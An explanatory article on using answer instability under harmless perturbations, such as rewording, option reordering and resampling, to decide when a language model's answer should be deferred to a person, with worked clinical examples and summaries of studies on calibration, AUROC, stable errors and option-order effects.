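# Using prediction instability under harmless perturbations to decide when an AI model should defer

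## The signal and the decision it serves

A large language model may change its answer when a user rewords the question, reorders the answer options or runs the model again. This prediction instability tends to be more common on questions the model gets wrong, so developers can use it as a warning sign. They put each question to the model several times, release the answer if the replies agree, and pass the case to a person or a stronger system if they conflict. The practice is part of uncertainty estimation, the branch of machine learning that tries to score how likely an output is to be correct.

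*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model that sometimes named KRAS G12C as the target of the lung cancer drug sotorasib and sometimes KRAS G12D, although the instructions were identical each time. The correct answer is G12C. Suppose an oncology clinic's software asks a model which mutation a patient's lung tumour must carry before the patient can start sotorasib, and offers KRAS G12C, KRAS G12D, EGFR L858R and BRAF V600E as options. The software asks eight times: three times with the options reordered, three times with the question reworded, and twice with the reasoning sampled afresh (a model picks its words partly at random, so it can reason differently on a second run). The model answers G12C six times and G12D twice.

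The software must now either release G12C or withhold it and send the case to an oncologist, without knowing whether the answer is correct. If the clinic requires all eight replies to match, the oncologist spends a few minutes on a question the model had right. If five of eight are enough, the software releases G12C, but it will also release a wrong mutation the next time five of eight replies agree on one. These mistakes are not equally serious. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, cite a randomised trial in which physicians' diagnostic accuracy fell by 14 percentage points when they saw erroneous model suggestions, even though they had training in AI literacy and were free to ignore the model.

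### The terms, with small numbers

A *harmless perturbation* is a change to the input or the sampling that leaves the correct answer unchanged. Moving KRAS G12C from option A to option D is harmless, provided the software compares answers by mutation rather than by letter. Changing "must carry" to "must not carry" is not harmless, because it changes the question. Each version of a case produced by a harmless perturbation is a *variant*. The sotorasib case has eight variants.

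*Instability* is disagreement among a model's answers to the variants of one case. The simplest way to measure it starts with the *agreement share*, the fraction of variants that received the most common answer. In the sotorasib case, this is 6/8, or 0.75. One minus the agreement share can serve as a warning score, which is 0.25 here. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models* (Hariprasad, 2026) also uses the agreement share, for clinical questions in five wordings, where the answers A, B, B, B, A give 3/5, or 0.60.

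The *flip rate* is the fraction of cases in a set in which at least one variant changes the answer, so 30 such cases among 200 make a flip rate of 15%. It depends on the number of variants, because each additional variant is another chance for the answer to flip. *Stable Scores, Unstable Answers* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions about video, counts flips over ten option orders. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability*, count them over about five paraphrases of each question about a chest X-ray. The flip rates from these two studies are therefore not comparable.

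*Deferral* means withholding the model's answer and passing the case to a person or another system. A deferral rule has a *coverage*, the fraction of cases the model answers itself, and a *selective error*, the error rate among those cases. Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) provide real figures for both in *When Models Hesitate*. They gave four models the same 130 prompts (school mathematics, multiple-choice questions and formatting tasks) five times each, for a total of 520 pairs of prompt and model. All five answers matched in 421 pairs, and the shared answer was wrong in 40 of them. The answers differed in the other 99 pairs, which had 61 errors.

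A rule that defers on any disagreement would therefore have a coverage of 421/520, or 81%, and a selective error of 40/421, or 9.5%. Without deferral the error rate is 101/520, or 19%, so the rule halves it. But the rule also defers 38 correct answers and fails to defer 40 of the 101 wrong ones.

The same rule does worse on medical exam questions. Wang and colleagues drew eight answers to each question in MedQA, a set of US medical licensing exam questions. All eight matched at the first attempt on 59% of the questions, and 13.4% of those unanimous answers were wrong.

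*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and observed accuracy. If a system is well calibrated, about 80 of every 100 answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. An answer with five-out-of-five agreement can still be wrong, even though its agreement share looks like a probability of 100%. In the data from Arana and colleagues, unanimous answers were right 90.5% of the time, and 86.6% of the time on MedQA.

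### A good ranking can leave many errors

Researchers usually grade a warning score by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1. For example, two wrong answers might score 0.50 and 0.25, and two right answers 0.25 and 0. There are four ways to pair a wrong answer with a right one. The wrong answer scores higher in three of these pairs and ties in one, so the AUROC is 3.5/4, or 0.875.

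This calculation does not depend on how many answers are wrong. For example, two models might each handle 1,000 cases. For both, the variants disagree in 60% of the cases the model gets wrong and 10% of the cases it gets right, and the clinic defers whenever they disagree. The AUROC of this yes-or-no signal is (1 + 0.60 − 0.10)/2 = 0.75 for both models.

| | Accurate model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
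| Wrong answers before deferral | 50 | 400 |
| Cases deferred | 125 | 300 |
| Coverage | 87.5% | 70% |
| Wrong answers released | 20 | 160 |
| Selective error | 2.3% | 22.9% |
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.75 |

A clinic that knew only the AUROC could not tell these two apart, though one releases eight times as many errors. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) object to AUROC as a measure of failure detection because it ignores the performance of the underlying classifier. They want any evaluation to cover both the classifier and the score.

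A more extreme case is an untuned version of the chest X-ray model LLaVA-RAD. Sadanandan and Behzadan found that it answered "yes" to 89.6% of their questions about one set of images, and they judged it clinically unhelpful. Yet a score computed from the model's own probabilities predicted which answers would flip under rewording with an AUROC of 0.95, higher than for any of their tuned models on those images. The AUROC was high because a model that nearly always answers "yes" rarely flips, and the few answers that do flip are its least confident ones.

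### Why deployers want the signal, and what they pay

The check needs no labels at run time because the software compares the model's answers with one another, so it works on a new patient whose diagnosis nobody knows yet. It also needs no access to the model's internals. Many companies sell their models only through interfaces that withhold token probabilities and internal activations, and Wang and Zhang (2026) point out in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* that methods based on outputs alone are then often the only feasible ones. They say a deployer can use the resulting score to decline to answer, look the claim up elsewhere, send the question to a stronger model, or hand it to a human expert.

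*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* makes a similar case for a method that samples several answers and compares their meanings. The method requires no retraining, works across different models, and could be added to a hospital's existing workflow as a safety gate.

Agreement can be measured without labels, but somebody still has to decide how much is enough. The only way to know what error rate a threshold produces is to test it on cases with known answers. Selective classification and conformal prediction, two statistical methods for setting such thresholds, both start from labelled cases.

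Checking for instability requires extra queries. With eight variants per question, a clinic that has 1,000 questions a day pays for 8,000 model runs instead of the 1,000 needed to answer each question once. The runs can go in parallel, so the wait need not grow eightfold. Arana and colleagues used five runs per prompt, and Farquhar and colleagues used ten. Arana and colleagues list repeated sampling as a limitation because it may be prohibitive where users need fast replies, and they suggest that a system could stop sampling early. Deferral also takes staff time. At the 81% coverage of the earlier example, staff must handle 190 of the 1,000 questions.

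### Where the idea came from

Medical imaging researchers did something like this before anyone did it with chatbots. Their method, test-time augmentation, runs a trained network on several altered copies of one image. In *Aleatoric uncertainty estimation with test-time augmentation for medical image segmentation*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2018) formulated it mathematically for segmentation, the task of outlining an organ or a tumour pixel by pixel. They treat a scan as one of many pictures the machine could have taken of the same anatomy, each with a different angle, scale or noise.

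Each run picks a random flip, rotation, scaling and noise level, applies the reverse of these changes to the scan, uses the network to produce an outline, and then maps that outline back to the scan's original position. After 20 runs on fetal brain scans, or 40 on brain tumours, each pixel has a set of predicted labels, and their spread is the measure of its uncertainty. Pixels with a wider spread were wrong more often. The method also produced fewer confident mistakes than the main alternative, which switches off random parts of the network but leaves the image unchanged. The team credits Ayhan and Berens (2018) with an earlier use of the method on photographs of the retina.

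Multiple-choice questions need a step like the one that moves the outline back. After reordering the options, the software must translate the chosen letter back into the option it stood for, or it will count a flip when the answer hasn't changed.

Repeated sampling from language models first became popular as a way to get better answers. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled 40 chains of reasoning for each problem and kept the most common final answer. This raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. Five or ten samples were usually enough to get most of the gain.

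A vote uses the samples to choose an answer and then discards the disagreement among them. An answer that wins 40 of 40 votes and one that wins 21 of 40 lead to the same output, but deferral depends on the difference. In a side analysis, the Google team found that agreement rose with accuracy, and they suggested low agreement as a sign of low confidence.

Others soon built methods on the disagreement between a model's answers. In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) had GPT-3 write 238 biographical passages, drew 20 further samples for each, and checked every sentence in the passages against the samples. They expected the samples to agree on facts the model had learned and differ on invented ones. In *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar grouped free-text answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same answer. They then computed entropy,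 a measure of spread that is zero when all the answers agree. Farquhar and colleagues later tested this semantic entropy across 30 combinations of model and task, and stated that it does not help when a model is consistently wrong.

*SPUQ* (2024) then combined rewording and resampling in one score. In its example, a model asked whether Jay-Z will reach the age of 60 before Kendrick Lamar wrongly answered "No" with a likelihood of 92%. The answer looked secure when the model was resampled on the original wording, but it changed when the question was paraphrased.

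### Rating a model and judging a case

A hospital choosing between models might compare their flip rates. Once it is running a model, it might compare patients' cases and defer those with unstable predictions. People often treat evidence for one of these uses as evidence for the other.

Average accuracy can hide instability. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models paraphrases of factual and mathematical questions. Accuracy typically changed by no more than five percentage points, yet in up to 47% of the paraphrase sets, some of a model's answers to the same question were graded correct and others incorrect. The changes in each direction largely cancelled out in the average.

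A buyer who chooses the model with the fewest flips may get a less accurate one. In Hariprasad's results for five small open models that run on ordinary computers, Gemma 2 had the highest average agreement shares, 0.845 to 0.888 depending on the question set, but got only 33.0% to 43.5% of the questions right. On 77 of 200 MedQA questions, it gave the same wrong answer to all five wordings. Llama 3.2 was less stable, at 0.774 to 0.807, but got 49.0% to 65.0% right. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026), which measures how irrelevant added text changes the answers of recent models, warns that a small instability figure can partly be a floor effect where accuracy has little room to change.

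A high flip rate can also mislead, because a model that flips often may still be right most of the time. The untuned MedGemma model that Sadanandan and Behzadan tested flipped on 74% of chest X-ray questions but had an accuracy of 78.7%. Its flip rate looks disqualifying as a rating, and a rule that defers on any flip would leave it only 26% of the cases to answer. Both measures improved after fine-tuning, with the flip rate falling to 13% and accuracy rising to 91.4%.

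None of this counts against using instability to decide when a model should defer on individual cases, which requires only that the model's unstable answers be wrong more often than its stable ones. Arana and colleagues measured AUROC separately for each of four models and found values between 0.64 and 0.80. GPT-4o, which made few errors, had the lowest value, with a confidence interval that extended down to 0.51, barely above chance.

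The deployer has to measure instability on the model that will answer. *Stable Scores, Unstable Answers* compared pairs of models on identical questions in identical option orders. The models flipped on the same questions more often than chance would predict, so some of the instability comes from the questions themselves. But a large share of the flips occurred in only one model of the pair, so a list of difficult cases made with one model would miss many that are unstable in another.

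## What disagreement proves and what agreement leaves open

If two doctors give different answers to a question with one correct answer, at least one of them is wrong, but if they agree, they may both be right or both be wrong. In *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) starts from this asymmetry to work out what we can conclude about test-takers without an answer key. The same asymmetry applies when one model answers several variants of the same case.

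### The minimum number of wrong answers

Suppose a case has exactly one correct answer, and a model's answers to eight variants split 5-2-1. The correct answer may be any of the three the model gave, or one it never gave. At best it is the answer with five votes, so at least three of the eight answers are wrong. Whatever the split, the correct answer cannot have more votes than the most common answer, which gives:

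share of variants answered wrongly ≥ 1 − agreement share

For an 8-0 split, the right-hand side is zero. The split proves nothing, because all eight answers may be wrong.

| Split | Votes for the correct answer | Share wrong | Proved by the split | Hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-2-1 | 5 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 0 |
| 5-2-1 | 2 | 6/8 | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| 5-2-1 | 1 | 7/8 | 3/8 | 4/8 |
| 5-2-1 | 0 | 8/8 | 3/8 | 5/8 |
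| 8-0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8-0 | 0 | 8/8 | 0 | 8/8 |

The bound applies to the average error across variants, so the most common answer may still be right. In the sotorasib case, the 6-2 split proves only that at least two of the eight answers were wrong. Exactly two were wrong, so the software would have been right to release the majority answer, G12C.

The minimum error rate can also be far below the real one. In Hariprasad's tests on clinical questions, Gemma 2's agreement shares prove that at least 11.2% to 15.5% of its answers were wrong, but the model got 56.5% to 67% of the questions wrong.

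Corrada-Emmanuel gives an example in which two graders, GPT-4 and a panel of humans, each labelled 25 pairs of chatbot replies as "first is better", "second is better" or "tie". From the totals for each label, he proves that at least one grader was less than about 46% accurate on at least one label. GPT-4's actual accuracy on ties was about 14%. The proof is sound, but it can't give a tighter bound without an answer key.

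The bound also holds only if there is one correct answer. If two antibiotics suit an infection equally well, a model that names each of them half the time makes no mistake. With two acceptable answers, the minimum falls to one minus the combined share of the two most common answers, or 1/8 for the 5-2-1 split.

*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why even a coherent model might contradict itself. The question may have several reasonable readings, or the model may have no preference among the options. The paper cites an experiment that forced models to choose which country's citizens to save, and the answers varied from run to run. When another team added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

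Graham and colleagues then wrote 175 questions meant to exclude both explanations and asked their models each one 20 times. The leading commercial models took an average of 1.06 positions per question, where 1 means no contradiction. So some of the disagreement in other tests may come from the questions. This matters less for deferral, since an ambiguous case may well deserve a person's attention, but it is a problem for anyone who uses instability to count errors.

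### Variance and bias

When a model gets a case wrong, its answers may scatter over the options, or it may keep giving the same wrong answer. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) calls the first kind of error *variance* and the second *bias*. Statisticians usually measure these by retraining a model many times. Hägele and colleagues instead kept the model fixed and varied the sampling and the example questions in the prompt, which is close to what a deferral check does.

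For multiple-choice answers, Graham and colleagues show that this method of splitting the error comes down, apart from a constant factor, to approximately the following sum:

share wrong = (1 − agreement share) + (agreement share − share correct)

The first term is variance and the second is bias, and they match the last two columns of the table above. Instability measures only the variance. In a stable error, the agreement share is 1 and the share correct is 0, so the whole error is bias and the warning score is zero. An error can also combine both. If the five matching answers in a 5-2-1 split are wrong, part of the error is bias, but a rule that defers on any disagreement still applies.

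Drawing more samples of the same kind does not reduce bias. Hägele and colleagues drew 320 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini to each question in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and averaged them in batches of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to the batch size, while bias stayed the same. But a different kind of perturbation may help, as paraphrasing did in the Jay-Z example from *SPUQ*. So what counts as bias depends on which perturbations the deployer has tried.

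Bias also determines whether a majority vote improves with more samples. Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, define a "truth margin", the expected vote share of the correct answer minus that of the most popular wrong one:

truth margin = p − κ(1 − p)

Here p is the model's accuracy on the question, and κ is the fraction of its wrong answers that are the most common wrong answer. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time. If half of its wrong answers are the same, the margin is 0.40 − 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.10, and a large enough vote will almost certainly pick the correct answer. If 90% of them are the same, the margin is 0.40 − 0.9 × 0.60 = −0.14, and more samples only make the wrong answer more likely to win.

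Shen and Yao drew 20 samples per question on two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions and examined the questions on which the majority was wrong. The wrong answers clustered on particular options instead of spreading evenly, and on many questions they were all identical. They clustered more in larger models and in those built for reasoning. If this holds generally, the errors of better models will produce less disagreement.

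*Optimal Linear Combination of Classifiers* (2021) points out that when a classifier's most common prediction is wrong, more scatter lowers its average error, because a different prediction at least has a chance of being right. Developers should therefore be careful about training a model to be more consistent. If training turns a 5-2-1 split with a wrong majority into an 8-0 split for the same wrong answer, the model makes more errors on that case and loses the disagreement that could have signaled an error.

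Hägele and colleagues also report that the longer a model reasons, the larger the share of its error that comes from variance. That share is a poor guide to how many errors an instability check would catch. Graham and colleagues ran invented vote counts through Hägele and colleagues' code. A model that gives the correct answer in eight of nine samples gets the maximum score of 1.000, because its only error is a departure from its usual answer, while a model that gives the same wrong answer in eight of nine gets 0.125. Deferring the first model's case would gain nothing, since the majority answer is already right.

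### The most a check can catch

The numbers in this table are illustrative. Each model handles 1,000 cases, and the software defers every case with any disagreement.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers before deferral | 100 (10%) | 50 (5%) |
| Stable errors among them | 40 | 40 |
| Wrong answers deferred | 60 | 10 |
| Right answers deferred | 140 | 60 |
| Cases the model answers itself | 800 | 930 |
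| Selective error | 5% (40 of 800) | 4.3% (40 of 930) |

The check halves the weaker model's error rate but cuts the stronger model's by only about a seventh. Staff review 3.3 cases for every error they find with the weaker model, and seven with the stronger one. Even if they get every deferred case right, 40 errors remain in each set of 1,000, so the two systems end up equally accurate. The only difference is that staff review 130 fewer cases with the stronger model.

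A different threshold would not remove those 40 errors, because the weaker model's stable errors have the same agreement share, 1, as its 760 stable correct answers. No score based on agreement alone can separate the two groups, so deferring the stable errors would mean deferring everything.

The example assumes that the stronger model makes as many stable errors as the weaker one. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) supports this assumption. It reports that larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many stable ones, or slightly more.

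### Do right answers agree more than wrong ones?

Instability is only useful for deferral if wrong answers tend to disagree more than right ones. Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, turned this assumption into three testable statements about a model's answers to the same question:

- **Sim-Correct:** a correct answer is more similar to the other correct answers than an incorrect answer is.
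- **Sim-Separate:** correct answers are more similar to one another than incorrect answers are to one another.
- **Sim-Any:** a correct answer is more similar to all the other answers, right or wrong, than an incorrect answer is.

Only Sim-Any leads directly to a usable score, because at run time nobody knows which answers are correct.

The team used eight datasets for question answering, news summarisation, and translating questions into the database language SQL. They generated 30 answers per question, five at each of six temperatures (a setting that controls how random the model's word choice is). For most experiments they measured the similarity of two answers with the Jaccard index, which is the number of items two sets share divided by the number that appear in either. They compared the average similarity for correct and incorrect answers, using a t-test to check whether the difference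 was larger than chance would explain.

When Xiao and colleagues pooled all the questions in a dataset, correct answers had the higher average in all eight datasets and for all three statements. But a deployer has to judge one case at a time, and they call the pooled difference "problematic" as a measure of how well these methods work. So they also randomly divided each dataset into groups of questions and counted how many groups passed the test.

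On Natural Questions, a difficult question-answering dataset, 60% of groups passed only when each group contained about five questions. On the SQL dataset Spider, 80% passed with about four questions per group. The support for single cases is therefore weaker than the pooled result suggests, but it is hard to say how much weaker. Some small groups may have failed only because they held too little data. But the t-test probably lets too many groups pass, because it treats pairs of answers as independent even though each answer appears in 29 pairs.

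Stable errors also affect the three statements differently. If all 30 answers to a question are wrong, Sim-Correct excludes the question because there is no correct answer to compare them with. The other two statements include it, and its near-identical wrong answers count against the hypothesis. This may partly explain why Sim-Correct showed the largest differences. The best-supported version of the hypothesis therefore leaves out the cases an instability check would miss.

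On two of the three SQL datasets, the hypothesis also held less well for a fine-tuned model than for one shown only a few examples. Xiao and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may make wrong answers less varied.

Even so, an answer's average similarity to the others was a fairly good warning signal. The best versions had an AUROC of 0.85 on CoQA (questions about a passage), 0.80 on TriviaQA (trivia questions) and 0.76 on Spider. But the Spider model got only about 21% of its queries right, and using the score to choose which answers to keep raised accuracy, averaged over all levels of coverage, to just 35%.

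### The objection that agreement is only clustering

Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, that the field has made a category error. In their view, most uncertainty methods for language models are just unsupervised clustering, which groups items by similarity without using any correct answers. Semantic entropy explicitly groups answers by meaning. Other methods link similar answers in a network and estimate the number of distinct meanings from its structure. Clustering can show that a model's answers form one tight group, but not that those answers are correct.

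Chen and colleagues extend the argument to P(True), a method that asks a model whether its own answer is true and takes the probability it gives to "True" as its confidence. Their evidence is a plot of the model's internal activations in which high- and low-confidence answers form separate groups. This is the least convincing part of the paper. They concede that the mechanism is different, and a classifier trained on correct answers, which they recommend as an alternative, could produce the same kind of plot.

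They also tested whether different methods flag the same cases, using the model Qwen2.5-32B on QASC, a set of science questions. For each method, they took the 10% of cases with the highest uncertainty, then measured the overlap between each pair of lists with the Jaccard index. The last column below converts their figures into how many cases two lists of 100 would share.

| Methods compared | Jaccard index | Shared cases per 100 flagged |
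|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy and the network method | 0.134 | 24 |
| Semantic entropy and P(True) | 0.080 | 15 |
| Network method and P(True) | 0.224 | 37 |
| Two random lists | 0.053 | 10 |

The overlap is low for all three pairs, even for semantic entropy and the network method, which both measure disagreement among sampled answers. A clinic that switched from one of these two to the other would send mostly different patients to its doctors. But these figures come from one model and one dataset. Low overlap also does not show that either method fails to find errors. If a model made 300 errors in 1,000 cases, two methods could each flag 100 of those errors and no other cases, and have only 15 in common.

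The more important disagreement is over whether a partial filter is good enough. Chen and colleagues argue that high AUROC values don't make agreement an adequate proxy, because easy cases dominate those values and the correlation fails where the model is confidently wrong. In their view, a method with an AUROC of 0.80 has failed in its main safety purpose if it gives high confidence to one specific factual error. They want evaluations to report how many errors a method catches when it raises false alarms on fewer than 0.1% of correct answers.

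They are right that agreement does not measure truth, and the check misses the 40 stable errors in the example above. But their standard is too strict for deferral. They borrow it from research on privacy attacks, where exposing even a few people's data is a serious breach, whereas a false alarm in a clinic may take up a few minutes of an oncologist's time. In the example, the check raises false alarms on 140 of the weaker model's 900 right answers, or 15.6%, and still halves that model's error rate.

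An imperfect predictor of error can be useful if the deployer has tested it on labelled cases. For the weaker model, such a test would show that about 30% of unstable answers are wrong (60 of 200), compared with 5% of stable ones. The clinic can then decide whether 5% is acceptable. For the stronger model, the figures would be 14% and 4.3%, and the clinic might reasonably spend staff time on something else. Chen and colleagues warn against skipping the test and treating stable answers as correct.

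Inconsistency among a model's probability estimates can also indicate error. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested whether seven models' estimates obey the law of total probability. For example, a model's estimate of the chance that a flight will be late should equal the average of its estimates for stormy and calm weather, weighted by how likely each is. Measuring the mismatch doesn't require knowing the correct answers, yet within every model, answers with a large mismatch had two to five times the error of coherent ones. Some mismatches persisted under rewording. When the direct estimate and the weighted average conflicted, which one was more reliable depended on the model.

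Better formulas for scoring agreement among one model's answers are unlikely to add much. In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) estimated the best that any such formula could do by training a neural network on labelled cases to predict errors from the pattern of agreement among sampled answers. On two question-answering datasets and three models, the best existing formula came close to that estimated limit, though which formula was best varied. The limit rose when they also compared the answers with those of a second model, in some cases even when the second model was weaker.

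## Reordering the answer options

Software can reorder a question's options without changing a word, so nobody has to check that the meaning survived. For multiple-choice questions, this makes reordering the simplest harmless perturbation. The check has four steps:

1. Choose the orders in which to show the options.
2. Ask the model the question once in each order.
3. Translate each letter it returns back into the option that stood beside that letter.
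4. Count how often the model chose the same option.

Without the third step, the result can be the opposite of the truth. In *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, Park and Lee (2026) asked the small open model Phi-3-mini which type of energy a radiator gives off. They rotated the four options so that each appeared once at every letter. The model answered "A" every time, so it chose a different option each time.

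| Options shown as A, B, C, D | Letter | Option chosen |
|---|---|---|
| heat, light, solar, electrical | A | heat (correct) |
| electrical, heat, light, solar | A | electrical |
| solar, electrical, heat, light | A | solar |
| light, solar, electrical, heat | A | light |

The agreement share is 4/4 when counted by letter, so the software would release an answer that depends entirely on which option came first. Counting by option instead gives 1/4, the lowest possible share with four variants, so the case goes to a person.

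Some questions need their options kept in order. "All of the above" makes no sense as the first option, and "both A and C" can refer to different options after a shuffle. Software can keep "none of the above" last and shuffle the rest, but it should skip questions whose options refer to one another by letter.

Reordering is also a problem when the options form an ordered scale. In *Maya a1*, Khan and Logesh L (2026) studied Laya, a small model that sorts customer messages and similar texts, and rotated options only where they had no natural order. Laya's urgency scale, for example, has the levels "not urgent", "soon" and "blocking". Laya computes an average level from its probabilities, which only works if the levels are in order. Reversing such a scale at least keeps neighbouring levels together.

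### Two, four or 24 orders

Four options can be ordered in 24 ways, and few deployers will run the model 24 times per case. The usual shortcuts are to present the options in the original order and in reverse, or to use the four cyclic shifts, which move the options round in a circle as in the radiator example.

In *Metric assessment protocol in the context of answer fluctuation on MCQ tasks*, Goliakova, Renard and colleagues (2025) ran ten open models on 17 tasks, most with four answer options, and tested every possible order of the options. They then used R² to measure how well the flip rate from a smaller set of orders predicts the flip rate from all of them, where 1 is a perfect prediction.

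| Orders used, for four options | Runs | R² with the full flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two random orders | 2 | 0.48 |
| Original and reversed | 2 | 0.83 |
| Four random orders | 4 | 0.94 |
| Four cyclic shifts | 4 | 0.95 |
| All orders | 24 | 1 |

Four runs are therefore enough to rank models and tasks by their flip rates, but they are less reliable for judging a single case. Ok and colleagues tested eight open models with the answer options in all 24 orders. On average, 37.7% of questions flipped under the four cyclic shifts and 47.2% under all 24 orders. So about 15% of the questions with stable answers under the four shifts flipped in at least one of the other 20 orders.

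With three or more options, the reversed order is not one of the cyclic shifts, so a model's answer can stay the same under every shift and still change under reversal. If the original order in the sotorasib question is G12C, G12D, L858R, V600E, no cyclic shift puts G12D directly above G12C, but the reversed order does. A model that errs only in that arrangement would pass the four-shift check. A clinic that can run the question eight times could use the four shifts and the reverse of each, so that G12D is above G12C as often as below it.

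Averaging over cyclic shifts has the same gap. In *Consider, Then Choose*, Huang, Teng and colleagues (2026) asked the open model Qwen3-8B to sort bank customers' messages into 20 categories. Randomly shuffling the categories changed 17.0% of its answers. When they averaged the model's probabilities over all 20 cyclic shifts, shuffling the starting order still changed 10.3%.

Detecting instability takes more reorderings when a question has more options. Khan and Logesh L found that two random orders exposed 77% of the unstable three-option questions, but only 48% of the 12-option questions that proved unstable across six orders. Six orders also missed some unstable 12-option questions. When they tried 24 orders, the flip rate on the 12-option questions rose from 26.7% to 35.2%.

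A model that samples its answers may change them even when the options stay in the same order. Ok and colleagues tested three closed GPT models, comparing two runs with the same option order to two runs with different orders.

| Model | Answers changed by repeating | Answers changed by reordering |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 16.8% | 21.0% |

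The difference was larger than chance would explain only for GPT-6 Luna. For the other two models, repeating the request would have produced about as much disagreement as shuffling the options. But the result depends on the set-up. Huang and colleagues got identical answers from GPT-6 Luna when they repeated a request, while shuffling changed 13.2% of them. Deployers should compare repeated and shuffled requests on their own system before they attribute any disagreement to option order.

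### Why the answer moves

Phi-3-mini's answers to the radiator question followed the letter A, or perhaps the first position in the list. Cyclic shifts cannot separate the two, because A always comes first. To isolate the effect of position, Khan and Logesh L gave Laya 12 options with identical descriptions and assigned the letters at random. Each position should have received 8.3% of the probability, but the shares ranged from 4% to 18%.

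A model's preference for certain option letters explains which letter a changed answer moves to better than it explains why the answer changes. Ok and colleagues estimated how strongly each of 41 open models favoured each letter, then divided that preference out of the model's probabilities. The changed answers then spread more evenly over the letters, but the flip rate barely changed. Among questions with at least three options, 3.5% stopped flipping and 2.7% started. The correction uses one average preference per model, so it may miss preferences that vary from question to question.

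Near-ties are a better predictor of flips. When the two leading options had similar probabilities in the original order, the answer was much more likely to change. Ok and colleagues used the gap between those two probabilities to predict which questions would flip, and the median AUROC was 0.85. It was still 0.76 among questions that a model got wrong in every order, so the gap does more than pick out the hard questions. (These AUROCs are for predicting flips, not errors.)

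Huang and colleagues found the same pattern by asking a separate yes-or-no question about each option, so the order of options could not affect the scores. In at least 90% of flips, at least one of the conflicting answers was among the three highest-scoring options. With 20 options, shuffling changed more than a third of Qwen3-8B's answers when the highest score was below 0.8, and 7% when it was at least 0.999. Models are uncertain more often when they have more options, which helps explain why the flip rate on the bank messages rose from 4.7% with two options to 17.0% with 20.

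Huang and colleagues tested whether only the candidates' positions matter, using 600 questions with 20 options each. One shuffle swapped the three candidates among themselves and left the other 17 options in place. Another moved only those 17, so the candidates kept their positions and letters.

| Options that moved | Answers changed, Qwen3-8B | Answers changed, Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Only the three candidates | 14.0% | 7.2% |
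| Only the other 17 | 15.3% | 6.0% |
| All 20 | 17.8% | 11.0% |

Shuffling only the options that the model had nearly ruled out changed its answer about as often as shuffling only the candidates did. A preference for certain letters or places cannot explain the changes from the first shuffle, because the candidates stayed where they were. Both shuffles changed more answers when the model was unsure, so it seems that when candidates are nearly tied, the surrounding options can easily change which one the model picks. The effect may be much weaker with four options, because three candidates leave only one other option, which cannot be shuffled by itself.

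### What a steady average can hide

Suppose a model always answers "A" on a test that spreads its correct answers evenly over four letters. It scores about 25% in every order, so its accuracy looks robust even though reordering changes the content of every answer. Goliakova and colleagues saw a milder version of this in real models, where gains on some questions and losses on others cancelled out, as they did under paraphrasing.

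Accuracy does put a ceiling on the flip rate, because every question that flips has at least one wrong answer. With K options and K cyclic shifts, Ok and colleagues derive:

flip rate ≤ K × (1 − average accuracy)

A model that is 90% accurate on four-option questions could therefore flip on as many as 40% of them. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) reports that shuffling the options had no detectable effect on the accuracy of three of four frontier models on 100 MedQA questions, but this result does not show how many answers changed. In *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026), shuffling produced a flip rate of 59.1% on medical questions.

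Goliakova and colleagues propose a stricter measure, "worst accuracy", which counts a question as correct only if the model gets it right in every order tried. An average accuracy of 50% could mean a model is right on half the questions in every order, or right on every question in half the orders. Worst accuracy is 50% for the first model, which has some answers a deployer could rely on, and 0% for the second, which has none.

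### How well order disagreement finds errors

Khan and Logesh L tested Laya on 951 questions with three, five or 12 options. A language model wrote the questions and their labels, and a second model agreed with 94% to 99% of the labels, depending on the question set. Reordering the options changed Laya's answer to 245 questions, a flip rate of 25.8%. The flip rate was 54% in the third of questions where Laya was least confident, 16% in the middle third and 8% in the most confident third.

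Laya was right 41.6% of the time on the questions where its answer flipped and 78.6% of the time on the rest. From these figures we can calculate what would happen if a deployer deferred every question where the answer flipped. The second column shows the same calculation for Maya-v1, a version of Laya that the pair fine-tuned on further examples with shuffled options.

| | Laya | Maya-v1 |
|---|---|---|
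| Error rate without deferral | 30.9% | 13.7% |
| Coverage | 74% | 93% |
| Selective error | 21.4% | 10.4% |
| Share of errors deferred | 49% | 29% |
| AUROC | 0.67 | 0.63 |

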